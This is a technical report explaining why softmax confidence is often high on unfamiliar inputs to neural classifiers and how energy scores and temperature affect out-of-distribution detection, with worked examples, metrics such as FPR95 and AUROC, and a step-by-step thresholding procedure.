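# Softmax Confidence on Unfamiliar Inputs, and Its Correction by Energy Scores and Temperature Tuning

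## Logits, softmax and the task of flagging unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or news stories into subjects. Most neural-network classifiers assign a probability to every class, and users commonly treat the largest probability as a measure of how far to trust the answer. This is least safe when an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Recognising such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Most deep-learning methods for it date from after 2016, and many are post-hoc, meaning they work on the outputs of a finished classifier without changing its weights.

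A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird, frog and truck, has no class for a picture of an apple. Given one, it must still divide a total probability of 100% among its ten classes, so the largest share cannot fall below 10%. The output might be "frog, 35%", which would make a careful user suspicious, or "frog, 97%". The design assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption, and nobody can guarantee that it holds once a system is in use.

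### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, the logit. With $K$ classes the logits form a vector $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Its probability, $\max_k p_k$, is the softmax confidence, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, which is called shift invariance.

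Suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph of a dog the logits 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and they add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives 84.4% for dog, 11.4% for cat and 4.2% for truck. The softmax confidence is the largest of these, 84.4%.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the label is dog and would be 2.17 if the label were cat. The loss shrinks as the correct class gains probability, but it never reaches zero. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 98.0% and cuts the loss to 0.02 without changing the predicted class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) connects this to overconfidence, because a network that already classifies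 almost all of its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by raising its confidence.

Every example that contributes to the loss has one of the known labels, so training sets no target for the logits on the apple or any other input outside the known classes.

### Calibration, failure detection and OOD detection

People use softmax confidence for three different jobs, and a number that does one of them well may do another badly.

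Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with predicted class $\hat{Y}$, true class $Y$ and confidence $\hat{P}$, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

The probability here runs over inputs from one fixed distribution, normally the one that supplied the training data.

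Failure detection is the task of catching the classifier's mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) formalises it as a filter that keeps a prediction if its confidence score reaches a threshold and withholds it otherwise. The score only needs to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to every input and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate correct predictions from errors. Squaring every confidence would spoil good calibration but leave the ranking unchanged.

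OOD detection sorts inputs by whether they come from the training distribution, regardless of whether the prediction is right. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it labels an ordinary bear from the training distribution "ape", the prediction is wrong but the input is in-distribution (ID). An ape of a breed absent from the training data is arguably OOD, even if the classifier labels it correctly. A picture of a house number is OOD, and the classifier is certain to get it wrong because neither available label fits.

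A classifier can also have low confidence on a familiar input. Many photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes, and a good classifier divides its probability among them. This uncertainty about which known label applies differs from uncertainty about whether any does, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores computed from logits separated photographs showing several classes from images of new classes only a little better than chance.

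### Semantic and covariate shift

An input can be unfamiliar because its class is new (semantic shift), as with the apple, or because a known class looks different (covariate shift), as with a blurred truck or a bird drawn as a cartoon. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between image and label, stays fixed. It defines semantic shift as the case where the training labels and test labels do not overlap.

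The distinction between a new class and an unusual example of a known class is less clear than the definitions suggest. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier that is trained only on dogs and vehicles and then given a picture of a cat. Going by labels, the cat belongs to a new class. But a network that has learned to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, which would make the cat an unusual example of a known class.

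Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count covariate-shifted images as ID in their widely used benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5*, arguing that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts make the classification task ill-posed even though the list of labels stays the same, and that a system should detect those. Each position suits some inputs. A classifier should cope with mild blur, but an artefact that hides the relevant part of a scan should trigger a warning. Tests of a detector therefore mean little until the person deploying the classifier has decided which shifts count as unfamiliar.

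Some semantic shifts are also harder to detect than others. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of everyday objects, as "near" OOD data. They use handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as "far" OOD data, which is easier to detect.

### From a score to a decision

A detector consists of a score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. It accepts an input as familiar if $s(x) \geq \tau$ and flags it otherwise. The score can be softmax confidence or any other number computed from the logits, such as the energy score. In this report, a higher score means a more familiar input, though some papers reverse the sign.

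Consider ten images, six of them ID and four OOD, in order of their scores:

| Score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only six ID images, the detector must accept all six to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the four OOD images, at 0.96 and 0.75, also reach this threshold, so FPR95 is 50%. The threshold can be set with ID data alone, by sorting the scores of held-out familiar inputs and cutting off the bottom 5%. OOD examples are needed only to measure how many OOD inputs the detector accepts.

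AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counted as half. The toy list contains 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. All six ID images score higher than each of the OOD images at 0.55 and 0.40, five score higher than the one at 0.75, and two score higher than the one at 0.96. The AUROC is therefore (6 + 6 + 5 + 2)/24 = 19/24, or 79%. A random score would give 50% and a perfect one 100%.

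If the lowest ID image score rose from 0.60 to 0.80, the threshold would rise with it and FPR95 would halve to 25%, but AUROC would rise only to 83%. This is because FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical familiar inputs, while AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody may ever use. Neither measure accounts for how common unfamiliar inputs are, which matters a good deal in practice. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises about 50 false alarms for every OOD input.

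Published FPR95 figures also need checking because papers define the measure differently. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class. Under this convention, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026), which evaluates on the OpenOOD data, defines its FPR@95 as the share of ID inputs rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy list, catching all four OOD images means rejecting everything up to 0.96, including four of the six ID images, so the reversed measure is 67% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

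### The 2016 baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the method that later work uses for comparison. It is a simple detector that flags an input if its softmax confidence is low, and it requires no retraining. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on both failure detection and OOD detection, using image and text classifiers and a speech recogniser. The table below shows some of their OOD results. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and the model in the last row labels each word of a newspaper text with its part of speech.

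| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean softmax confidence on the unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | random Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST | typeface characters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | random Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | weblog text | 61% | 93% |

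The last two columns show that softmax confidence was misleading as a probability but useful for ranking inputs. A digit classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, so a user who trusted every answer above 90% would have accepted a lot of noise. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. Similarly, the CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong answers on familiar images had a mean confidence of 80%, yet softmax confidence separated them from right answers with an AUROC of 93%. The weakest result in the table is for weblogs, whose text is unusually close to the training data and has the same kinds of word to label.

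Softmax confidence remains a strong baseline for failure detection. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with more elaborate scores from several research fields. Softmax confidence, either plain or averaged over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, was the best or nearly the best on familiar test data and under covariate shift, but it had no such advantage on new classes. Yang and colleagues measured both failure detection and new-class detection, averaging over 13 networks trained on ImageNet. Softmax confidence and the energy score were almost equal at detecting new classes, with AUROCs of 79.8% and 79.9%, but softmax confidence was better at detecting failures, with 86.9% against 83.1%.

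Their comparison of softmax confidence with the largest raw logit helps to explain how such a gap can arise. The two scores ranked images of new classes almost identically, but the raw logit gave higher ranks to familiar photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. This improves its results on new-class detection, where those photographs count as ID, but worsens them on failure detection, where they should be flagged.

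The baseline often fails to detect OOD inputs. Wang and Xiao report an AUROC of 88.65% for softmax confidence on a recent CIFAR-10 network with Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, a harder test than the scene photographs used in 2016. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores computed from logits, including softmax confidence and energy. This means that a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats softmax confidence as a useful baseline but an insufficient safety mechanism.

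Anyone who tries the baseline should compute it in 64-bit arithmetic. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, softmax rounds the top probability to exactly 1 when one logit is far above the rest, so inputs that differed in confidence become tied. Using the same vision transformer and the same CIFAR-10 images, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC for failure detection of 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit.

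Adding a detector to a trained classifier means choosing a score to rank inputs by and a temperature, the positive number that divides all the logits before the score is computed. It also means choosing a threshold score below which to distrust the classifier's answer, and a test of whether the detector works, including which unfamiliar inputs to test it on.

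## Why softmax confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

In the 2016 tests, a digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Explanations of such results often blame softmax as a whole and run together four separate causes:

- Softmax ignores any amount that all the logits share, so its output does not depend on whether the logits as a group were high or low.
- It divides probability among the known classes only. It answers "which of these?" and never "any of these?".
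- The gaps between logits can grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data.
- A network can reduce a familiar and an unfamiliar input to the same internal features, and then nothing computed from those features can separate them.

This distinction affects which remedy to choose. For example, the energy score keeps the amount shared by all the logits, which softmax cancels out, so it helps only to the extent that losing this amount causes the high confidence.

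### The discarded offset

Adding a number $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and this factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This proves shift invariance. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the largest exponential shows what softmax confidence does depend on. If $m$ is the predicted class,

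$$\max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq m} e^{-(z_m - z_j)}},$$

so only the gaps between the largest logit and the others count. The logits (10, 5, 4) have gaps of 5 and 6, which give a confidence of 1/(1 + 0.0067 + 0.0025) = 0.991. The logits (6, 1, 0) have the same gaps and therefore the same confidence, although every logit is lower by 4. If familiar inputs usually had a top logit near 10, someone reading the logits might become suspicious of the 6. Someone reading the probabilities would have no reason to.

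The offset is also the only thing that softmax discards. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

so anyone who has the probabilities needs just one more number, the log-sum-exp on the right, to reconstruct every logit. It is 10.009 for the logits (10, 5, 4) and 6.009 for (6, 1, 0).

Programmers routinely rely on shift invariance when computing softmax. The exponential of 1,000 is too large for a computer's standard number formats, so practical code first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, as *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) describes. No exponential can then exceed 1, and the probabilities stay the same.

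Training does not set the offset directly either. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. These derivatives add up to zero, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) describes the loss as flat in this direction. The offset a network gives an input is a side effect of the weights it learned to get the gaps between logits right.

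In real networks the offset varies considerably. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, studied networks that classify every point of an image separately. Within a single image, the log-sum-exp had an average standard deviation of 1.1 for aerial photographs of roads, 2.5 for street scenes and 8.8 for brain scans. Some of this variation may duplicate information already in the probabilities. For example, if a network's logits always added up to zero, its log-sum-exp would still differ between inputs, but one could calculate it exactly from the probabilities. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the offset provides any extra information about familiarity.

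Shift invariance holds only for the values that go directly into softmax. Some models first apply another function to the logits, such as $s \tanh(z/s)$, which keeps every value between $-s$ and $s$. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that shifting all the logits equally before such a function changes its outputs by unequal amounts. For example, the logits (10, 5, 4) and (6, 1, 0) differ only by a shift of 4. With $s = 10$, the first set becomes about (7.6, 4.6, 3.8) and gives a confidence of 93.3%, while the second becomes about (5.4, 1.0, 0) and gives 98.3%.

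### Probability for known classes only

Suppose a lynx walks past a wildlife camera whose classifier was trained to recognize only deer, foxes and badgers. An ideal observer might estimate a 2% chance that the animal is one of those three species and a 95% chance that it is a fox if it is one of them. Softmax assigns probabilities only among the known species, so it can represent the 95% but not the 2%. An output of "fox, 95%" would be correct given that the animal is one of the three species, even though the overall chance of a fox is only 1.9%.

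This differs from the discarded offset. A network could use the offset to record that an input resembles none of the classes, but training on known classes alone gives it no reason to do so. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that they trained to tell automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10 and then tested on images that plainly showed dogs. The network confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. It had learned whatever features separate trucks from automobiles, and the dogs happened to have some of them.

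More training data of the same kind does not help. Li and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. Such a layer averages over many plausible sets of weights, so it can lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs if those sets give different predictions for them. As the training set grew, the plausible weights became more alike, and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse until it approached that of an ordinary network. Even with unlimited data, which would remove all uncertainty about the weights, some inputs would still be unfamiliar.

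Adding a class for "anything else" lets softmax assign probability outside the known classes, but the network then needs training examples for that class. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

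### Logit gaps far from the training data

The best-known theoretical result on overconfidence is about networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks assign some class a confidence close to 1 on inputs far enough from the training data in almost any direction.

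The proof starts from the shape of the function that a ReLU network computes. Its layers are linear apart from the ReLU, which is linear on either side of zero. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $z = Vx + a$. Each class has its own row $v_k$ in the matrix $V$. The theorem has one condition, which is that no region's matrix contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

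$$\lim_{t \to \infty} p_k(tx) = 1.$$

Here $tx$ is the input with every number in it multiplied by $t$. As $t$ grows, $tx$ travels outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so once the line has left a region it cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them forever. From then on the gap between two classes is

$$z_k(tx) - z_j(tx) = t\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

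The class $k$ with the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$ is unique except in exceptional directions, because no two rows are identical. When it is unique, the part multiplied by $t$ is positive for every rival $j$, so every gap grows linearly with $t$ and the confidence approaches 1. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. A higher fixed temperature doesn't help, because it only slows the growth of the gaps.

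The theorem concerns only these gaps, not the offset. Suppose two two-class networks each take a single number $x$ as input, and the first has logits $(2x, x)$ while the second has logits $(-x, -2x)$. The gap is $x$ in both, so at $x = 10$ both have a confidence of 99.995%, but the larger logit is 20 in the first network and −10 in the second. With a score that includes the offset, inputs further from the data would look unfamiliar in the second network but increasingly familiar in the first. Recovering the offset therefore does not always correct this kind of overconfidence.

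Radial basis function (RBF) networks make the same point from the other side. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \beta_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from all the training examples every bump fades to zero. The logits then all approach zero, the gaps close, and every class gets a probability near $1/K$. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example, and let $A$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed differences between their weights $\beta$. Every probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if

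$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.6 is enough, and making the weights a hundred times larger raises this only to 3.4. An RBF classifier uses the same shift-invariant softmax as a ReLU network, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from the layers before the softmax.

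*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of such results, and notes that the theorem is about ReLU. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, showed that confidence can approach 1 in this way only if the gap between the largest logit and every other logit grows without limit. This cannot happen in networks with layer normalisation, which keeps the logits bounded by rescaling the values inside the network separately for each input. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because it rescales every input by amounts fixed during training. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that inserting one normalised layer is enough to guarantee stable extrapolation in a network that already fits its training data as well as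 possible. Confidence can still be high when the logits are bounded. If the largest possible gap is 20, a two-class network can reach a confidence of 99.9999998%.

Rashid and colleagues propose a remedy for networks without this protection. They add an extra class whose logit depends on the squares of the network's final features. Far from the training data, this logit outgrows the others, which depend on the unsquared features, and the network classifies the input as "none of the known classes". Their method also needs examples of unfamiliar data for training.

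The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. To test what happens in practice, they multiplied images of uniform random noise by increasing factors and recorded the smallest factor at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the multiplied pixels to the permitted range, which made the images valid again. In all four cases, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. Multiplying uniform noise by 8 and clipping it at 1 sets about seven in eight values to the maximum, so these are mostly very bright images, far from anything in the training set.

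Smoothed noise, which is less extreme, caused less overconfidence, with mean confidence ranging from 46% for the MNIST network to 83% for the CIFAR-10 one. When the researchers searched near each noise image for the most confident version, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, mean confidence rose to 100% for all four networks. The altered noise then almost always received higher softmax confidence than real test images, with AUROCs between 0% and 3.5%. The permitted range of pixel values therefore contains many overconfident regions, although an ordinary unfamiliar image need not fall into one.

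### Different inputs with the same features

A network first reduces the input to a list of numbers, its final-layer features $h$. The last layer then computes a logit for each class, $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the class's weight vector and $b_k$ is a constant. If a familiar and an unfamiliar input have the same features, they also have the same logits, so softmax confidence, energy and every other score computed from the features will be the same for both.

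Training does little to make a network keep information that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. The task did not require telling cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A detector based on the distance between an input's features and the training features reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The problem is smaller in larger modern networks but does not disappear.

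Inputs with different features can also have the same logits. A ResNet-18 has 512 final features but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing the logits. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot that softmax confidence and energy share, because both depend only on the part of the features that lines up with the classifier's weights. Softmax then removes one of the remaining ten dimensions, the offset shared by all the logits. Softmax therefore discards far fewer dimensions than the last layer does, though these counts don't measure how much each dimension reveals about unfamiliar inputs.

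### Why softmax confidence works as well as it does

Softmax confidence would be useless for OOD detection if these causes always applied fully, and many researchers have said roughly that it is. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects their statements, including one from Mukhoti and colleagues in 2021 that softmax entropy is "inherently inappropriate to capture epistemic uncertainty". Entropy here measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge rather than from real ambiguity between known classes.

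*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examines why softmax confidence works much better in practice than this suggests. Its published AUROCs ranged from 75% to 99%, and methods designed specifically to capture epistemic uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. The paper identifies two tendencies of trained networks that usually lower their confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

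One reason softmax confidence can be low on unfamiliar inputs is that networks spread their classes evenly. Under simplifying assumptions, a regularised cross-entropy loss is smallest when the weight vectors have equal length and the same angle $\theta$ between every pair, where $\cos\theta = -1/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. With three classes, the angle is 120 degrees. The features of each class form a tight cluster in the direction of its weight vector, which leaves large areas between the clusters where confidence is low and unfamiliar inputs can land. Tests on trained networks showed roughly this arrangement, except that related classes, such as dog breeds, had weight vectors somewhat closer together.

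One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the last-layer weights matters. These weights were fixed in various positions in a small network, the other layers were trained on three classes of MNIST digit, and pictures of clothing served as unfamiliar data. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the versions with evenly spread or learned last-layer weights had a high AUROC for detecting the clothing.

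The other tendency is filtering. Deep networks learn to respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, or contains them in odd combinations, so its feature vector is shorter or points between the clusters. Pearce and colleagues express the combined effect in a deliberately simplified formula. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1, and the feature vector $h$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the weight vector of the predicted class. Then

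$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert h \rVert\left(\cos\theta + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right)}.$$

With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 that points exactly in its class's direction gets a confidence of 99.99%. Halving the length lowers this to 96.6%, halving the cosine lowers it to 98.0%, and halving both lowers it to 70%. An input can therefore be quite strange in one respect and still get a confidence that most users would accept, although that confidence may be lower than for familiar inputs.

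As a more demanding test of filtering, they shrank the MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black or white pixels and trained a network on them. They then drew $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) patterns at random from all those possible at this size. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits.

This also explains why the two-dimensional plots that papers often use to illustrate overconfidence can mislead. With two input numbers, there is hardly anything to filter. The obvious way to make an unfamiliar input is then to move far from the data, as in the theorem on ReLU networks, rather than to show a different object, as it would be with photographs.

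*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports this account with results from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can classify a picture by comparing it with descriptions of the classes. Familiar images tended to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones. The gap between the top logit and the rest was therefore generally wider for familiar images, and softmax probabilities reflect that gap.

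The extreme form of the tendency to spread classes evenly is called neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites findings that networks close to this state separate OOD inputs less well. This is probably because a network that discards all variation within a class also discards the details that would distinguish an unfamiliar input.

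### How much shift invariance explains

Pearce and colleagues also tried to measure how much each kind of failure impairs the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five image collections, using the other four as unfamiliar data. They compared softmax entropy with feature density, a score that estimates how common an input's final-layer features are among the training images. Where feature density did better, the features must have contained the information needed to detect unfamiliar images, so they attributed the difference to softmax extrapolating beyond the data or to ambiguous familiar images, which rightly get low confidence. They attributed whatever feature density still missed to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images.

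| Training data | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
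| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The CIFAR-10 overlap of 0.7 in the original table must be a misprint for 10.7, because 100 − 89.3 is 10.7 and only that value gives the mean of 7.4. Rounding top probabilities to exactly 1 did no harm on these networks, although the table's caption lists it as the main cause.

On average, overlap caused more loss than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, but the balance depends on the task. Most of the loss on clothing came from how softmax used the features, while nearly all of it on CIFAR-100 came from the features themselves. Because the method assumes that the density estimate is accurate, it counts any error in the estimate as overlap.

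With networks pre-trained on ImageNet, both losses almost disappeared. Mean AUROC was 99.5% for softmax entropy and rounded to 100% for feature density. However, these networks were tested on different collections (satellite images, pets, flowers, beans and images of cancer). Telling flowers from satellite images is easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, so the improvement cannot be due to pre-training alone. Pre-training can also make the test data familiar. Li and colleagues saw detection jump among models whose pre-training collection included the supposedly new test classes.

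This experiment does not isolate the effect of the discarded offset, but it gives a rough upper limit on it. Feature density can use the offset and everything else that the last layer and softmax remove. It scored 4.2 points higher than softmax entropy, which was 11.6 points short of a perfect score. The offset could account for some or all of those 4.2 points, but not for failures to separate inputs whose features were already alike.

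The largest logit equals the logarithm of softmax confidence plus the log-sum-exp, so ranking inputs by the largest logit instead of by confidence restores the offset. Li and colleagues provide a newer, more direct comparison, reporting FPR95 for both scores on models trained on ImageNet. On unfamiliar images of textures, the largest logit did better for all 14 models, and the average FPR95 fell from 60% to 49%. The benefit was much less reliable on new classes of object. For ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, FPR95 rose from 77.4% to 80.4% on ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues' collection of new classes. It barely changed on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, going from 70.3% to 70.0%. For the largest model, a vision transformer pre-trained on a vast collection of images, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 56.2% to 44.8%.

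Even on textures, the offset was not always enough. Images of stripes received such high confidence that softmax confidence, the largest logit and energy all separated them from familiar images hardly better than chance.

Restoring the offset has limited value because the high confidence comes from the gaps between the logits, which the network sets before softmax is applied. Suppose the network subtracted the mean logit from every logit. Softmax would then discard nothing, because the logits would always add up to zero and could be recovered from the probabilities. But the probabilities would not change, so the network would be just as confident when it mistook dogs for trucks. Shift invariance hides one possible warning sign, which is quite useful on textures but helps little or not at all on many new classes.

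## Computing the energy score and what it measures

Softmax discards only one number, the log-sum-exp of the logits, and the energy score is that number with a minus sign. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using it in place of softmax confidence for any trained classifier. For an input $x$ with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the energy is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k / T),$$

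where $T$ is a temperature. Liu and colleagues set it to 1 because larger values made their detector worse. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the usual score is the negative energy, $-E(x)$, which is higher for more familiar inputs. At $T = 1$ it equals the log-sum-exp. The name comes from statistical physics, where a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state than in a high-energy one.

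The method is post-hoc and needs only the logits.

### Computing the score and setting a threshold

The whole procedure takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on held-out familiar inputs, meaning ID inputs that played no part in training, and save the logits.
2. For each input, find the largest logit $z_{\max}$ and compute $-E(x) = z_{\max} + \log \sum_k \exp(z_k - z_{\max})$.
3. Sort these values and take the 5th percentile as the threshold $\tau$. With 1,000 held-out inputs, this is roughly the 50th lowest value.
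4. For each new input, compute $-E(x)$ in the same way. Accept the input if the result is at least $\tau$, and flag it otherwise.

Subtracting the largest logit, $z_{\max}$, prevents overflow, as it does for softmax, but here the program must add it back at the end. Otherwise, the result is minus the logarithm of softmax confidence, which reverses the ranking given by the old baseline. For the logits (1000, 998, 990), the formula in step 2 gives 1000 + log(1 + 0.1353 + 0.00005) = 1000.127. Without the subtraction, overflow begins at a logit of only 11.1 in the standard 16-bit format, which many people use to save memory. Most numerical libraries have a log-sum-exp function that subtracts the largest logit and adds it back.

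The inputs used to set the threshold should be held out from training because training raises the scores of most training examples. A threshold based on those examples would usually be too high and would reject more than 5% of new familiar inputs. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the share of new familiar inputs that the detector accepts will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of 95%, compared with about 4.4 points with 100 held-out inputs.

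Energies have the same units as logits and no fixed range, so a threshold chosen for one network does not carry over to another. The threshold must be recomputed whenever the network is retrained or its input preprocessing changes.

Sign errors are also common. In *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.energy*, from the open-source detector library pytorch-ood, the description mentions negative energy, but the function returns $E(x)$ itself, so higher values mean less familiar inputs. Applying the rule in step 4 to this output would accept the unfamiliar inputs and flag the familiar ones. An AUROC far below 50% in a first test usually means the sign is wrong.

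The procedure requires access to the logits. Some services return only probabilities or their logarithms, and these are not enough in general. Applying log-sum-exp to log-probabilities gives

$$\log \sum_k \exp(\log p_k) = \log \sum_k p_k = \log 1 = 0$$

for every input, so a detector built this way would give the same score to everything.

### Relation to softmax confidence and the largest logit

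For the predicted class, the formula for $\log p_k$ in the previous section becomes

$$\log \max_k p_k = z_{\max} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j} = z_{\max} + E(x).$$

The logarithm of softmax confidence is therefore the largest logit plus the energy. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why softmax confidence is worse than energy at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit but a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

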